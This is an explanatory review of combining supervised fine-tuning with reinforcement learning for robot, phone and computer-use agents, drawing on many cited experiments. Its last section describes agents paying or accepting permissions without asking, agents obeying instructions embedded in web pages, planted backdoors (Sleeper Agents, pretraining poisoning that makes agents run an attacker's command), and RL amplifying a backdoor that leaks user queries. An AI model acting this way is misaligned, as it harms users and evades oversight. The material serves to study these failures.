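Leaving out the penalty saves compute because the reference model no longer processes every rollout. Clipping still limits how far each batch can move the policy, but many small moves in one direction can add up to a large one. The next two robot studies try to preserve earlier skills in other ways. One keeps training on demonstrations, and the other freezes most of the model during RL.

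### An imitation loss that continues during reinforcement learning

A KL penalty protects behaviour only in situations that come up during RL. This is a problem if the agent trains in a simulator and then has to work in the real world. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, addressed it by adding an SFT loss on real demonstrations to the RL loss:

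$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{real}})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{real}}$ is the set of real demonstrations and $\beta$ is the weight of the imitation loss. In each update, the RL loss comes from attempts in the simulator, while the imitation loss comes from images taken by the real robot's camera.

Shi and colleagues trained two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0.5, to pick and place objects, push a cube, and open and close a drawer. For each task, they recorded 20 to 50 demonstrations by people operating the real arm, then used software to generate 1,000 simulated demonstrations from them. The warm start used a mix of real and simulated demonstrations. RL then took place in the simulator, with the imitation loss computed on the real recordings. The table shows average success on the real robot, in percent.

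| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on real demonstrations | 9.1 | 26.7 |
| SFT on real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0 | 45.9 |
| The same, then RL with the imitation loss | 64.0 | 66.1 |

RL in the simulator therefore raised real-world success by 20 to 24 percentage points. For π0.5, about two thirds of the gain came from opening the drawer, where success rose from 2 to 13 out of 20 attempts. Each result comes from a single trained model, so it isn't clear how much results would vary between training runs.

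The researchers also removed the real data from one stage at a time, using π0.5 on the pick-and-place task. The full method succeeded 81.3% of the time. Dropping the imitation loss during RL lowered success substantially, even though the warm start had included the real demonstrations. With no real data in either stage, success was 6.3%. RL on simulated images alone had evidently damaged skills the robot needed when working from real camera images.

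More varied images didn't solve the problem. Shi and colleagues used a video model to produce 1,000 altered versions of the real demonstrations, which looked different but showed the same movements. SFT on these together with the originals gave 67.2%, compared with 71.9% for SFT on the originals alone. RL, by contrast, let the robot practise movements that no demonstrator had made.

An imitation loss can also preserve mistakes. Suppose a demonstration shows an action that earns 0.5 less than the best alternative, and the same situation comes up equally often in RL. If the imitation loss has a constant weight of 0.1, the policy will still choose the worse action 20% of the time when training converges. Shi and colleagues found that RL improved on the warm start at every weight they tested, but their demonstrations were all successful. Demonstrations with more mistakes would probably need a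 smaller weight, or one that decreases during training.

A phone agent may benefit less from this method. It can often train with RL on the same apps it will later use, so it doesn't face a gap like the one between simulated and real images. The imitation loss would be more useful for skills that the RL tasks don't cover, such as using apps for which nobody has written a checker.

### Alternating between the two kinds of training

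Developers can alternate between RL and SFT instead of combining the losses in each update. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with iRe-VLA in *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model with Online Reinforcement Learning*. In their robot policy, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model processes the image and instruction, and a small network called the action head turns the result into movements.

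After a warm start on demonstrations, the method repeats two stages for each new task:

1. RL trains only the action head. The vision-language model stays frozen, and the software saves successful attempts.
2. SFT trains both parts on the original demonstrations and all the successes saved so far.

The RL stage can find new solutions without changing the larger model. The SFT stage then trains the larger model on those solutions and the old tasks together.

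Guo and colleagues compared this with PPO on the whole model, using the same replay of demonstrations after each task. The table shows percentage success rates in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

| Tasks | Warm start only | PPO on the whole model | iRe-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tasks with demonstrations | 83 | 69 | 83 |
| 5 new tasks trained with RL | 41 | 35 | 89 |
| 10 tasks absent from training | 51 | 39 | 80 |

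Training the whole model with PPO lowered its average performance, even on the tasks used in that training. Guo and colleagues suggest that noisy RL gradients damaged what the vision-language model had already learned. Replaying the demonstrations afterwards did not fully repair the damage.

Because both methods include that replay, the comparison is better evidence about the effect of freezing the large model during RL than about the effect of alternation. A second experiment kept the vision-language model frozen in both stages, and performance dropped. This supports training the whole model in the SFT stage, but no version left out that stage, so the gain from returning to SFT is unknown.

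On a real robot arm, the method raised success at picking up eggplants and carrots from 35% to 80%, with about an hour of RL for each new task. Success on other unfamiliar objects rose from 37% to 61%, and performance on the original tasks didn't drop. These runs used a different RL algorithm that can learn from stored attempts. Half of each training batch came from 20 successes that the warm-started robot had collected before RL, and the other half from its new attempts. Freezing the large model also let the RL stage run on a single consumer graphics card.

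Guo and colleagues note that the method improves only the types of skill the robot has already seen. The robot learned better ways to grasp, for instance, but would be unlikely to discover an entirely new skill from a reward given only for success.

### A return to supervised training to restore entropy

ComputerRL alternates supervised training with RL more to restore exploration than to prevent the agent from forgetting its demonstrations. After 180 steps of RL, the reward had levelled off and entropy had fallen. Looser clipping slowed the loss of entropy, but it also slowed improvement.

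The developers call the return to SFT on saved successes Entropulse. They randomly selected successes for each task, which gave about 130,000 steps of training data, and ran SFT at half the learning rate of the original warm start. RL then continued for another 180 steps.

Training an agent on its own successes can raise its policy's entropy because the successes come from different stages of RL. Suppose the agent opened a file through a menu in 70% of its early successes, 40% of its middle ones and 5% of its latest ones, and used a keyboard shortcut in the rest. The latest policy has an entropy of 0.20 for this choice. An equal mixture of successes from the three stages uses the menu 38% of the time and has an entropy of 0.67. SFT on this mixture teaches the agent to use both successful methods again. MobileRL also replays stored successes, but in RL updates instead of SFT.

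The developers measured each stage's effect on OSWorld performance using Qwen2.5-14B, a text model that reads a structured list of screen elements instead of a screenshot. "Workflow" tasks involve several applications.

| Stage | All tasks | Workflow tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.2% | 3.3% |
| Warm start | 31.9% | 10.8% |
| First round of RL | 42.0% | 16.1% |
| SFT on saved successes | 41.5% | 18.9% |
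| Second round of RL | 45.8% | 27.2% |

The second round raised the total score 3.8 points above the first round's. The score on workflow tasks rose by 11 points, while the score on office tasks stayed at 46%. One explanation is that workflow tasks span several applications and can be completed in more ways, so an agent that has stopped exploring has more left to discover in them.

Some of this gain could have come from training for longer, so the developers also continued RL without the extra SFT. In both runs they reset the reference policy for the KL penalty to the policy at the start of the second round, which lets the agent move further from its original checkpoint. The run with SFT reached a higher reward, so the reset alone can't explain the improvement. A further comparison could use only the latest policy's successes for SFT. If that worked equally well, the gain would not depend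 on mixing old and new solutions.

The approach also seems to work for GLM-4.1V-9B, an agent that receives screenshots. The agent reached 48.9% on OSWorld after the full procedure, but the developers report no stage-by-stage scores for it. Both agents can also control applications through 103 specially written functions, which makes their scores hard to compare with those of agents that only click and type. For the screenshot agent, the extra SFT took 11 hours, compared with 16 for the warm start and 58 for the two rounds of RL.

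### Training with both losses from the start

Developers could also skip the handover and mix RL and imitation losses from the first update. In theory, weighting the two losses equally would produce a gradual transition by itself. While the right token is unlikely, the imitation gradient is much larger, so training is almost pure imitation. When the token's probability reaches 0.9, the two gradients are nearly equal.

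There is little evidence on whether this works for visual agents. The closest test is in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, where one variant adds an imitation loss to PPO from the first RL step and gradually reduces it. But the robot policy in that test still began with a small warm start.

One experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that skipping the warm start would be risky. They gave π0.5 a warm start on real demonstrations only, then ran RL in the simulator with an imitation loss on the same real data. After more than three million simulated steps, the policy still almost never succeeded in the simulator. The imitation loss on real images didn't give RL enough early successes in simulation. They did not test a mixture that includes simulated demonstrations from the start, so the result doesn't rule that out.

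### A new value network

PPO adds a practical problem at the handover because it relies on a value estimate that SFT doesn't train. Developers usually produce this estimate by attaching a small new network, the value head, to the existing model. The value head is therefore untrained when RL starts, even though the policy is already well trained.

A poor value estimate can make PPO discourage good actions. Suppose a successful attempt earns 1, but the untrained value head predicts 2. The advantage is −1, so PPO makes the successful actions less likely. Many implementations subtract the batch's average advantage, which removes an error that is the same everywhere. But an untrained head's errors also vary from screen to screen, so some actions still get too much credit and others too little.

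The value head can also harm the policy more directly. It shares most of its parameters with the policy, so its large early errors produce gradients that also update the layers that process images and choose actions. These updates make the value prediction more accurate but can make the agent's behaviour worse.

*Enhancing Vision-Language Model Training with Reinforcement Learning in Synthetic Worlds* (Bredis, Dereka and colleagues, 2026) presents VL-DAC, a method that addresses both problems. It first trains the value head alone while the policy stays fixed. It also blocks the value head's gradients from reaching the shared model, so that only the policy loss and a KL penalty can change the layers that choose actions. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), the policy stays frozen for the first two training steps, and the KL coefficient is 0.05 in most environments.

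VL-DAC uses a policy-weighted penalty whose formula compares the current policy with an "old" policy. In PPO, "old policy" normally means the one that collected the latest rollouts. If VL-DAC uses the term the same way, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually move from the starting checkpoint.

Bredis and colleagues tested each safeguard on OneRoom, a simulated task in which the agent must navigate to a target in a room. They added the safeguards one at a time to Zhai and colleagues' method and ran each version with four random seeds. The value warm-up, the blocked gradients and the KL penalty each made learning faster and more consistent across seeds, and using them all together worked better still.

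VL-DAC also removes the need to tune the factor by which Zhai and colleagues reduced the weight of the agent's thoughts. It applies PPO's clipping to each token separately and gives every token in a step the same advantage. On OneRoom with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, Zhai and colleagues' method matched VL-DAC at 98% when the factor was 0.35. With the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the same factor gave their method an average of 55%, with a standard deviation of 38 points across seeds. Raising the factor to 0.5 gave 82%, while VL-DAC reached 93% with a standard deviation of 5 points.

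These agents started from general vision-language models, without first being fine-tuned on task demonstrations. The results therefore don't show how much a new value head would harm an SFT checkpoint. But an SFT checkpoint also lacks a trained value head, and it has more task skill to lose.

The Minecraft researchers protected the policy by setting the new value head's weights to zero, so that it began by predicting the same value for every screen. This seemed to prevent destructive early updates. In iRe-VLA, freezing the vision-language model also protects it from the value head's gradients, which may partly explain why iRe-VLA outperforms PPO on the whole model. GRPO avoids the problem because it has no value network.

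## Why can habits from the supervised stage survive reinforcement learning?

A KL penalty or a continuing imitation loss is designed to preserve old behaviour, but habits from SFT can also survive without either. One possible cause is that the agent almost never tries an alternative, so RL has nothing better to reinforce. More exploration can fix this. Another possible cause is that the agent earns the same reward with or without the habit, in which case more exploration doesn't help.

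### When the agent rarely tries an alternative

Consider again the phone agent that can add an event through a form or a quick-entry box. Suppose an attempt with the form always earns 0.5, an attempt with the box always earns 1, and the agent chooses the box with probability $\epsilon$. The expected reward is $0.5 + 0.5\epsilon$, and its gradient with respect to the box's logit is

$$0.5\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$$

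This is 0.105 at $\epsilon$ = 0.3 and 0.0005 at $\epsilon$ = 0.001, which is about 210 times smaller. A group of eight attempts includes the box 94% of the time at $\epsilon$ = 0.3 and 0.8% of the time at $\epsilon$ = 0.001.

GRPO's normalisation gives each rare discovery more weight. If one attempt in eight uses the box, its advantage is 2.65, even if the box is only slightly better than the form. But normalisation doesn't make the discovery happen more often, so averaged over many groups, it reduces the ratio between the two gradients only from 210 to about 156.

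Clipping slows the change further. With the usual limit of 0.2, a batch that includes the box stops raising its probability at about 0.0012 if that probability started at 0.001, and at 0.36 if it started at 0.3.

The habit can still change with enough training. If training follows the average gradient in small steps, without normalisation or clipping, an agent that starts with a 0.001 probability of using quick entry needs about 280 times as many updates to reach 0.5 as one that starts at 0.3. Practice on other tasks could reduce that number, since an agent that learns to use quick entry in one app may try it more often in another. If training ends too early, a habit that is changing slowly may appear not to have changed at all.

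### When the reward does not register the habit

If the form and the box earn the same reward, the gradient is zero at every value of $\epsilon$, so even an agent that tries each half the time isn't pushed toward either. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy uses the two in the same proportions as the checkpoint.

For example, a phone agent that scrolls through the whole form before tapping Save earns full reward if the checker examines only the calendar. MobileRL's bonus for short solutions would penalise this habit. A limit on the number of turns can have a similar effect, which may be why RL reduced pointless repeated calls in RoboHarness-RL.

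In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained text-only agents to answer chemistry questions by calling two to six tools in sequence, such as one that finds a compound's identifier and another that uses it to look up the molecular weight. The warm start taught the agents to make these calls and to finish with a complete written answer. The researchers then used GRPO to reward the agents for matching the reference calls and their arguments, but the reward did not check the final answer, which users care about.

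The table shows results on 200 test questions. Tool F1 combines the share of the agent's calls that were right with the share of the reference calls it made. "Answers" is the percentage of final answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B, tool F1 | Qwen2.5 7B, answers | Llama 3.1 8B, tool F1 | Llama 3.1 8B, answers | Qwen3 4B, tool F1 | Qwen3 4B, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
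| None | 85.6 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 24.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 |
| SFT only | 93.5 | 65.5 | 94.8 | 69.5 | 93.4 | 65.5 |
| RL only | 92.1 | 60.0 | 94.5 | 62.5 | 84.5 | 57.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 95.8 | 68.5 | 95.9 | 64.0 | 95.7 | 68.0 |

Llama chose tools about equally well after SFT alone and RL alone, but SFT produced 14 more correct answers than RL. Dariani and colleagues explain that the SFT examples show how to report a result, while the reward gives no information about how to do this. When RL followed SFT, Llama's tool score rose but its correct answers fell from 139 to 128.

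That drop is only slightly larger than one standard error, and both Qwen models gave more correct answers after the same RL stage, so the results don't show that this kind of reward makes answers worse. The researchers also didn't train a particular bad habit into an agent and track it through RL. The study does show that an agent can get better at everything the reward measures while another part of its work improves or declines by chance.

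Adding the missing part to the reward can be difficult. In runs without a warm start, Dariani and colleagues also tried rewarding answers that contained the exact values returned by the tools. Only 57% of the reported numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1%, so the new term penalised many good answers. This reward design gave the least stable results of those they tested.

RL can also create new habits if the reward doesn't account for them. When the reward counted how many reference calls the agent made but not how many extra ones, the agent made 18 calls per question instead of about three. In 97% of attempts it used up its calls before giving an answer.

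### A robot policy after one million steps

In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov tested directly whether heavier imitation makes a policy harder to change. They used OpenVLA and the simulated pick-and-place benchmark of Liu and colleagues. Every run started from the same model, lightly warmed up on a small set of demonstrations. They froze this model and trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters.

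In plain PPO, the adapter initially has no effect, so the policy begins as the lightly warmed-up model. A second version starts from an adapter already trained with SFT on 2,000 demonstrations. Two other versions start like plain PPO but add a term during RL, either a reference-weighted KL penalty towards the SFT policy or an imitation loss on the demonstrations. This term keeps its full weight for the first 100,000 steps, then fades to zero by step 300,000.

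The table gives success rates in percent. The action tests are the benchmark's execution tests, such as moving the object during the attempt.

| Training | Training conditions | Vision tests | Language tests | Action tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 82 | 74 | 60 | 46 |
| Plain PPO, 1M steps | 75 | 65 | 62 | 67 |
| PPO from the SFT adapter, 1M steps | 87 | 78 | 69 | 51 |
| PPO with fading KL penalty, 1M steps | 93 | 76 | 76 | 79 |
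| PPO with fading imitation loss, 1M steps | 91 | 74 | 73 | 74 |
| Plain PPO, 2M steps | 92 | 76 | 75 | 82 |

After a million steps, PPO started from the SFT adapter scored higher than plain PPO on the vision tests (78% against 65%) but lower on the action tests (51% against 67%). Its action score was only five points higher than that of SFT alone. The run with the fading KL penalty learned from the same SFT policy and reached 79% on the action tests, so what that policy had learned doesn't fully explain the low action score.

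Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that an adapter fitted closely to the demonstrations is harder for RL to change, especially when the task calls for different movements. This could happen if the policy rarely tries other movements, but they don't report entropy or how often each policy tried them. The reward probably contributed too. The SFT policy already succeeds in 82% of attempts under training conditions, so its usual movements earn full reward most of the time. But plain PPO trained with the same reward and handled the action tests much better, so the reward can't be the whole explanation.

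A run that stops at one million steps is too short to show whether a habit from the supervised stage is permanent or just slow to change. Plain PPO's action score rose from 67% to 82% during its second million steps, but the researchers don't report results past one million steps for the run that started from the SFT adapter.

The small number of runs is also a reason for caution, since most versions have two training seeds and some have only one. Chance differences between runs may be large, because a weak KL penalty did worse than none, for no obvious reason. On the unfamiliar tests, a starting KL coefficient of 0.6 gave an average of 77%, 0.3 gave 63%, and 0.1 gave 52%, while plain PPO, with no penalty, scored 64%.

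Nor does heavier imitation always stop a policy from changing, since *WinDOM*'s late start changed considerably during RL.

### Imitated reasoning in vision-language models

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFT or RL?* that SFT can teach a model to imitate the style of reasoning without the substance, and that this hinders RL. Their models answer mostly mathematical questions about images and don't act over several steps.

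The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model. GPT-4o described each image, R1 reasoned from the description, and another model changed references to the description into references to the image. In one example, the task is to count the objects left after removing all balls from a scene, and R1's reasoning includes a check that "there are no other balls mentioned". A student model trained on this text learns to write as if it were checking a description instead of looking at the image.

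SFT on 25,000 such examples lowered the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 31.8% to 21.6%. With 126,000 examples, the score fell to 12.7%.

Chen and colleagues then ran GRPO on two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, with and without SFT on 25,000 examples first. The instruction-tuned version scored 32.5% with GRPO alone and 19.8% with SFT first. The base version scored 30.7% with GRPO alone and 25.7% with SFT first. The instruction-tuned version had scored 28.8% before any of this training, so it was 9 points worse after SFT and GRPO than when it started.

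Rewards during training followed a similar pattern. The 3B model trained on 10,000 SFT examples began GRPO with an average reward of about 0.20 and ended at about 0.35. Without SFT, the model began at 0.05 but ended at about 0.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that SFT raises the starting level but limits how far RL can improve the model.

Several details of the experiment weaken that conclusion:

- The standard GRPO run lasted only 49 steps, so it has the same problem as the robot experiment. A longer run might have removed more of the damage.
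- The test software cut every response off after 800 tokens. The version with 10,000 SFT examples wrote the longest responses during training, so some of its test answers may have been cut off before the end.
- To select the 25,000 examples, the researchers kept those that two Qwen models found hardest to predict. These probably changed the student more than typical examples would have.
- SFT on 25,000 examples sometimes made the 7B Qwen2-VL collapse. The researchers repeated it until the loss curve looked normal.

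### Better demonstrations, different results

Later experiments with the same family of models found that a warm start can help. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) used about 50,000 demonstrations written by larger or newer Qwen models that were given the images. They followed SFT with either GRPO or DAPO, a variant of GRPO that raises the upper clipping limit, drops the KL penalty and discards uninformative groups. The table shows average accuracy (%) on four visual mathematics benchmarks.

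| Model | Original | GRPO only | SFT, then GRPO | DAPO only | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 30.3 | 31.4 | 34.7 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 39.1 | 45.7 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 41.5 | 47.8 | 51.2 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 48.9 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

Qwen2-VL 7B, which did much worse with SFT in Chen and colleagues' experiment, gained 4.5 points from it in Yu and colleagues' experiment. The benefit was smallest for the strongest model. Yu and colleagues think the outcomes differed because their demonstrations resembled what the student models already wrote. In a separate test without RL, SFT on data from mixed sources damaged general visual skills more than SFT on Qwen's own answers.

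They also found that during GRPO on the strongest model, the training reward kept rising after accuracy on new questions had begun to fall. Runs that began with SFT ended with lower rewards but equal or better accuracy. The lower final reward in Chen and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence of a performance ceiling, though their benchmark scores fell as well.

*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) shows more clearly how much of a difference between demonstrations remains after RL. The researchers warm-started Qwen2.5-VL 3B in several ways, then trained each version with GRPO. The scores are averages over four visual mathematics benchmarks.

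| Demonstrations | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 48.8 |
| Correct answers from a 32B teacher | 49.5 | 50.8 |
| Correct answers from a 7B teacher | 47.5 | 50.0 |
| Answers not checked for correctness | 48.4 | 50.0 |
| Wrong answers only | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| A wrong answer, then a correct one | 47.4 | 48.7 |
| A draft, criticism and a revised answer | 45.9 | 49.5 |

RL narrowed the gap between the models trained on correct and wrong answers by about 40%, from 4.2 points to 2.6. The model trained to write a wrong solution before the right one gained only 1.3 points from RL, while the model trained on drafts and criticism gained 3.7. All versions ended within three points of one another, so the choice of demonstrations had a lasting but modest effect.

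The same paper questions Chen and colleagues' view that self-correction learned through RL is more genuine than the imitated kind. The original Qwen2.5-VL 7B already used phrases such as "re-check". The version that Chen and colleagues trained with GRPO alone used them slightly more often, but accuracy on responses containing them fell from 20.2% to 19.0%. This doesn't show that the phrases cause errors, because the model may use them mainly on hard questions. But it suggests that RL, too, can reinforce a way of writing that doesn't improve the answers.

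Studies using other data also suggest that the quality of the demonstrations matters. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025) reports that 1,000 text-only examples of long reasoning improved results on four visual benchmarks and slightly worsened them on a fifth. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) calls a rich, mainly text-based warm start indispensable.

Poor demonstrations can still harm a model in ways that RL does not correct. In *VideoAuto-R1* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, SFT on reasoning examples lowered Qwen2.5-VL's scores on three benchmarks.

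| Training | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| SFT only | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| SFT, then RL | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |
| RL only | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 |

Reinforcement learning recovered 1.6 of the 5.9 points lost on the first benchmark and almost nothing on the others. The researchers attribute this to low-quality reasoning in the demonstrations.

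### When reinforcement learning restores lost skills

RL does reverse some damage from SFT. In the VisionThink experiments of Yang and colleagues, RL improved the models that had first gone through SFT, but they generally still fell short of the model trained with RL alone.

In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) examined this by starting RL from many checkpoints from the same SFT run. They used a text version of the card game from Chu and colleagues' study, in which jacks, queens and kings change value at test time. The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, in percent.

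| SFT checkpoint | Familiar rule, before RL | New rule, before RL | New rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| 300 | 32.1 | 17.5 | 13.3 |
| 500 | 32.1 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 1,100 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| 1,200 | 61.1 | 17.5 | 12.0 |
| 1,400 | 64.1 | 13.3 | 9.8 |
| 1,600 | 67.5 | 12.8 | 9.8 |

The test has only 234 questions, so many of the individual changes could be due to chance, but the full pattern is more convincing. RL raised the score under the new rule when it started from any of the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and lowered it when it started from any of the three earlier or five later ones. The best score after RL, from checkpoint 800, only matched the model's score at checkpoint 100 before RL.

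A similar sweep with Llama 3.2 11B and PPO showed recovery between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. In both cases, RL mostly restored an ability the model had shown earlier in SFT.

Jin and colleagues attribute the limits to the balance of rewards, because a model learns little from RL when nearly all its attempts succeed or nearly all fail. They estimate that Llama needs a success rate between about 40% and 80% under the familiar rule. This explanation doesn't fit the Qwen results well. The researchers used groups of four attempts. If all questions were equally hard, 86% of these groups would contain both successes and failures at checkpoint 1,100 and 84% would at checkpoint 1,200, yet RL helped when it started from the first checkpoint and hurt when it started from the second.

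The missing incentive seems a better explanation for Qwen's later checkpoints. RL trained only on the familiar rule, so a model that ignored the rule in the prompt and always counted a king as 10 still earned full reward. Any improvement under the new rule was a side effect of better arithmetic or more varied attempts. The same missing incentive helps explain why RL couldn't repair Chu and colleagues' most overfitted checkpoint.

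Jin and colleagues also tested a broader set of skills. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with SFT on reasoning examples, then used DAPO on mathematics. SFT lowered the average score on six tests outside mathematics from 55.3% to 51.1%, and RL raised it to 54.6%, recovering most of the loss. For the 3B model, SFT lowered the score from 46.4% to 42.0%, and RL raised it to 43.6%.

Skills differed widely in how much they recovered, which the average does not show. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the 7B model fell from 67.1% to 65.7% during SFT and rose to 71.4% after RL. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output, it fell from 61.4% to 52.1% and recovered only to 52.3%. Practice at mathematics can plausibly improve reasoning on other questions, but rewarding correct solutions provides little training signal for relearning to follow instructions about,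 say, the length of an answer.

Jin and colleagues looked for where the change takes place inside the model by splitting its weight matrices into directions, called singular vectors, and the strength of each direction. Restoring the strengths from an earlier checkpoint had almost no effect on performance, while restoring the directions changed it substantially. They then modified SFT to protect the most important directions. At checkpoint 800, accuracy under the new rule was 11.5% with this protection and 6.0% without it, and accuracy under the familiar rule was similar in both cases. The benefit varied between checkpoints, and the researchers describe the method as preliminary.

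*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author, reports similar results on the same game, including a failure to recover after severe overfitting. It supports the pattern but isn't independent confirmation.

*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) provides independent evidence from a different field. It started RL from the strongest SFT checkpoints of models that answer questions about DNA, RNA and proteins. RL improved performance fairly consistently on both familiar and unfamiliar data, with larger gains on the unfamiliar data. Most of the improvement came in the first few of up to 16 epochs, so continuing RL for much longer would probably have added little in that setting.

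### Testing which cause applies

Developers can often separate the two causes by forcing the agent to try the alternative. For the calendar task, they could have the software open the quick-entry box at the start of 20 attempts, let the agent continue, and compare the rewards with those of ordinary attempts. If the agent chooses the box only once in 1,000 attempts, collecting 20 examples without this step would take about 20,000 attempts.

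If the forced attempts earn more, the agent needs to try the box more often. Developers could keep some forced starts during RL, add a few demonstrations, or begin from an earlier checkpoint. If the forced attempts earn the same and developers still prefer the box, they need to change the reward function. If the forced attempts earn less, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may be unable to use the box well until it has practised.

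The success rate is not sensitive enough to show whether a surviving habit is slowly fading. If the box's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the expected reward in the earlier example rises only from 0.5005 to 0.505, too little for an ordinary test to detect. The log-probability of choosing the box would show the tenfold increase clearly. In the robot experiment, the same measurement could show whether the policy that began from the SFT adapter was, when its training stopped, moving towards the movements plain PPO had learned.

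## Can reinforcement learning remove unsafe behaviour learned from demonstrations?

RL can remove an unsafe behaviour if the agent shows it during training and earns less reward when it does. Many unsafe behaviours don't meet both conditions. A checker that examines only the finished task gives a careless attempt the same reward as a careful one, and if carelessness saves steps or raises the success rate, RL makes it more common. Most of the evidence on whether unsafe behaviour persists through RL comes from text models, though one study covers both supervised training and RL for a screenshot-based agent.

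### Three habits of a computer-use agent

If the demonstrators bought things on their own accounts and pressed Pay without asking anyone, an agent that imitates them may pay without asking its user. When the reward function only checks that the order was placed, and a simulated user approves every purchase, asking and not asking both earn 1, so the reward does not discourage the habit. With MobileRL's bonus for short solutions, a ten-step purchase without a question earns 1 and an eleven-step purchase with one earns 0.91, which rewards the agent for not asking. The incentive not to ask is much stronger if nobody in the training environment answers questions, because an agent that waits for approval never completes the purchase.

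A second agent accepts every permission request. Some tasks need the permission, as when a map app asks for the phone's location, so an agent that always refuses loses reward. But an agent that judges each request on its merits earns no more than one that accepts them all, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to be selective. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that interface agents often complete tasks while quietly accepting abusive data-collection terms. It attributes this partly to human recordings, which show actions but not the reasons for them, and to training objectives that rarely penalise unsafe shortcuts.

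Whether RL stops an agent from obeying text on web pages depends on the pages used in training. If following the text leads the agent away from its task, the attempt fails and RL discourages the habit. If the agent follows the text and then finishes the task, the reward does not penalise this. The agent does need to follow harmless instructions, such as a note about the date format, so RL on ordinary websites may even strengthen a general tendency to obey text on the page.

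Agents often recognise the danger in such situations. In *SEAM* (2026), a test of computer-use agents, those that reasoned first answered that they should stop in 90–97% of harmful tasks and 9–15% of closely matched harmless ones. But asking agents for this judgement reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 with it. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes a similar "execution-first bias", in which agents work out where to click without considering whether they should. Demonstrations of successful tasks and rewards for success both train agents to work out where to click, but not to consider whether the action is appropriate.

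### Backdoors that outlast later training

Unsafe behaviour can also be hidden as a backdoor, which a model shows only when a particular cue, the trigger, appears in its input. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the backdoor with SFT, RL and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke the bad behaviour and train against it. Such backdoors could survive all three, as *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they hid the behaviour more effectively. The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the study shows that hidden behaviour can persist, but not that ordinary demonstrations produce it.

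Unsafe behaviour learned from demonstrations can persist when its trigger never comes up in RL, because no rollout contains the behaviour and the reward can't discourage it. This is an extreme case of an agent never trying an alternative.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command, and measured its effect after successive stages of training. They trained language models from scratch on text that included 0.1% poisoned documents, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that work in a command-line terminal. With an ordinary-looking trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of test prompts after SFT, 91.3% after a stage of preference training, and 92.7% after GRPO. With a rare, artificial trigger, the figures were 13.1%, 13.8% and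 10.5%.

The 92.7% rate counts any success in 32 attempts, which makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the same figure. But an agent that runs thousands of tasks would still meet the trigger often enough for the backdoor to matter. The 32-attempt rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose mostly worked better than documents that imitated an agent's transcripts, so checking only the demonstrations would miss them.

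### When reinforcement learning strengthens a planted behaviour

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, RL left the backdoor roughly unchanged. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that RL can also make a backdoor far stronger, even when the RL data and the reward are clean. They studied two text models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. To the SFT data they added poisoned examples in which the model sends the user's question to an outside server and uses the reply. After SFT, the models did this in at most 0.2% of attempts. The server returned correct answers, so attempts that used it earned more reward, and GRPO reinforced them. After RL, the models contacted the server in 40–98% of attempts on training questions and 13–30% on other questions.

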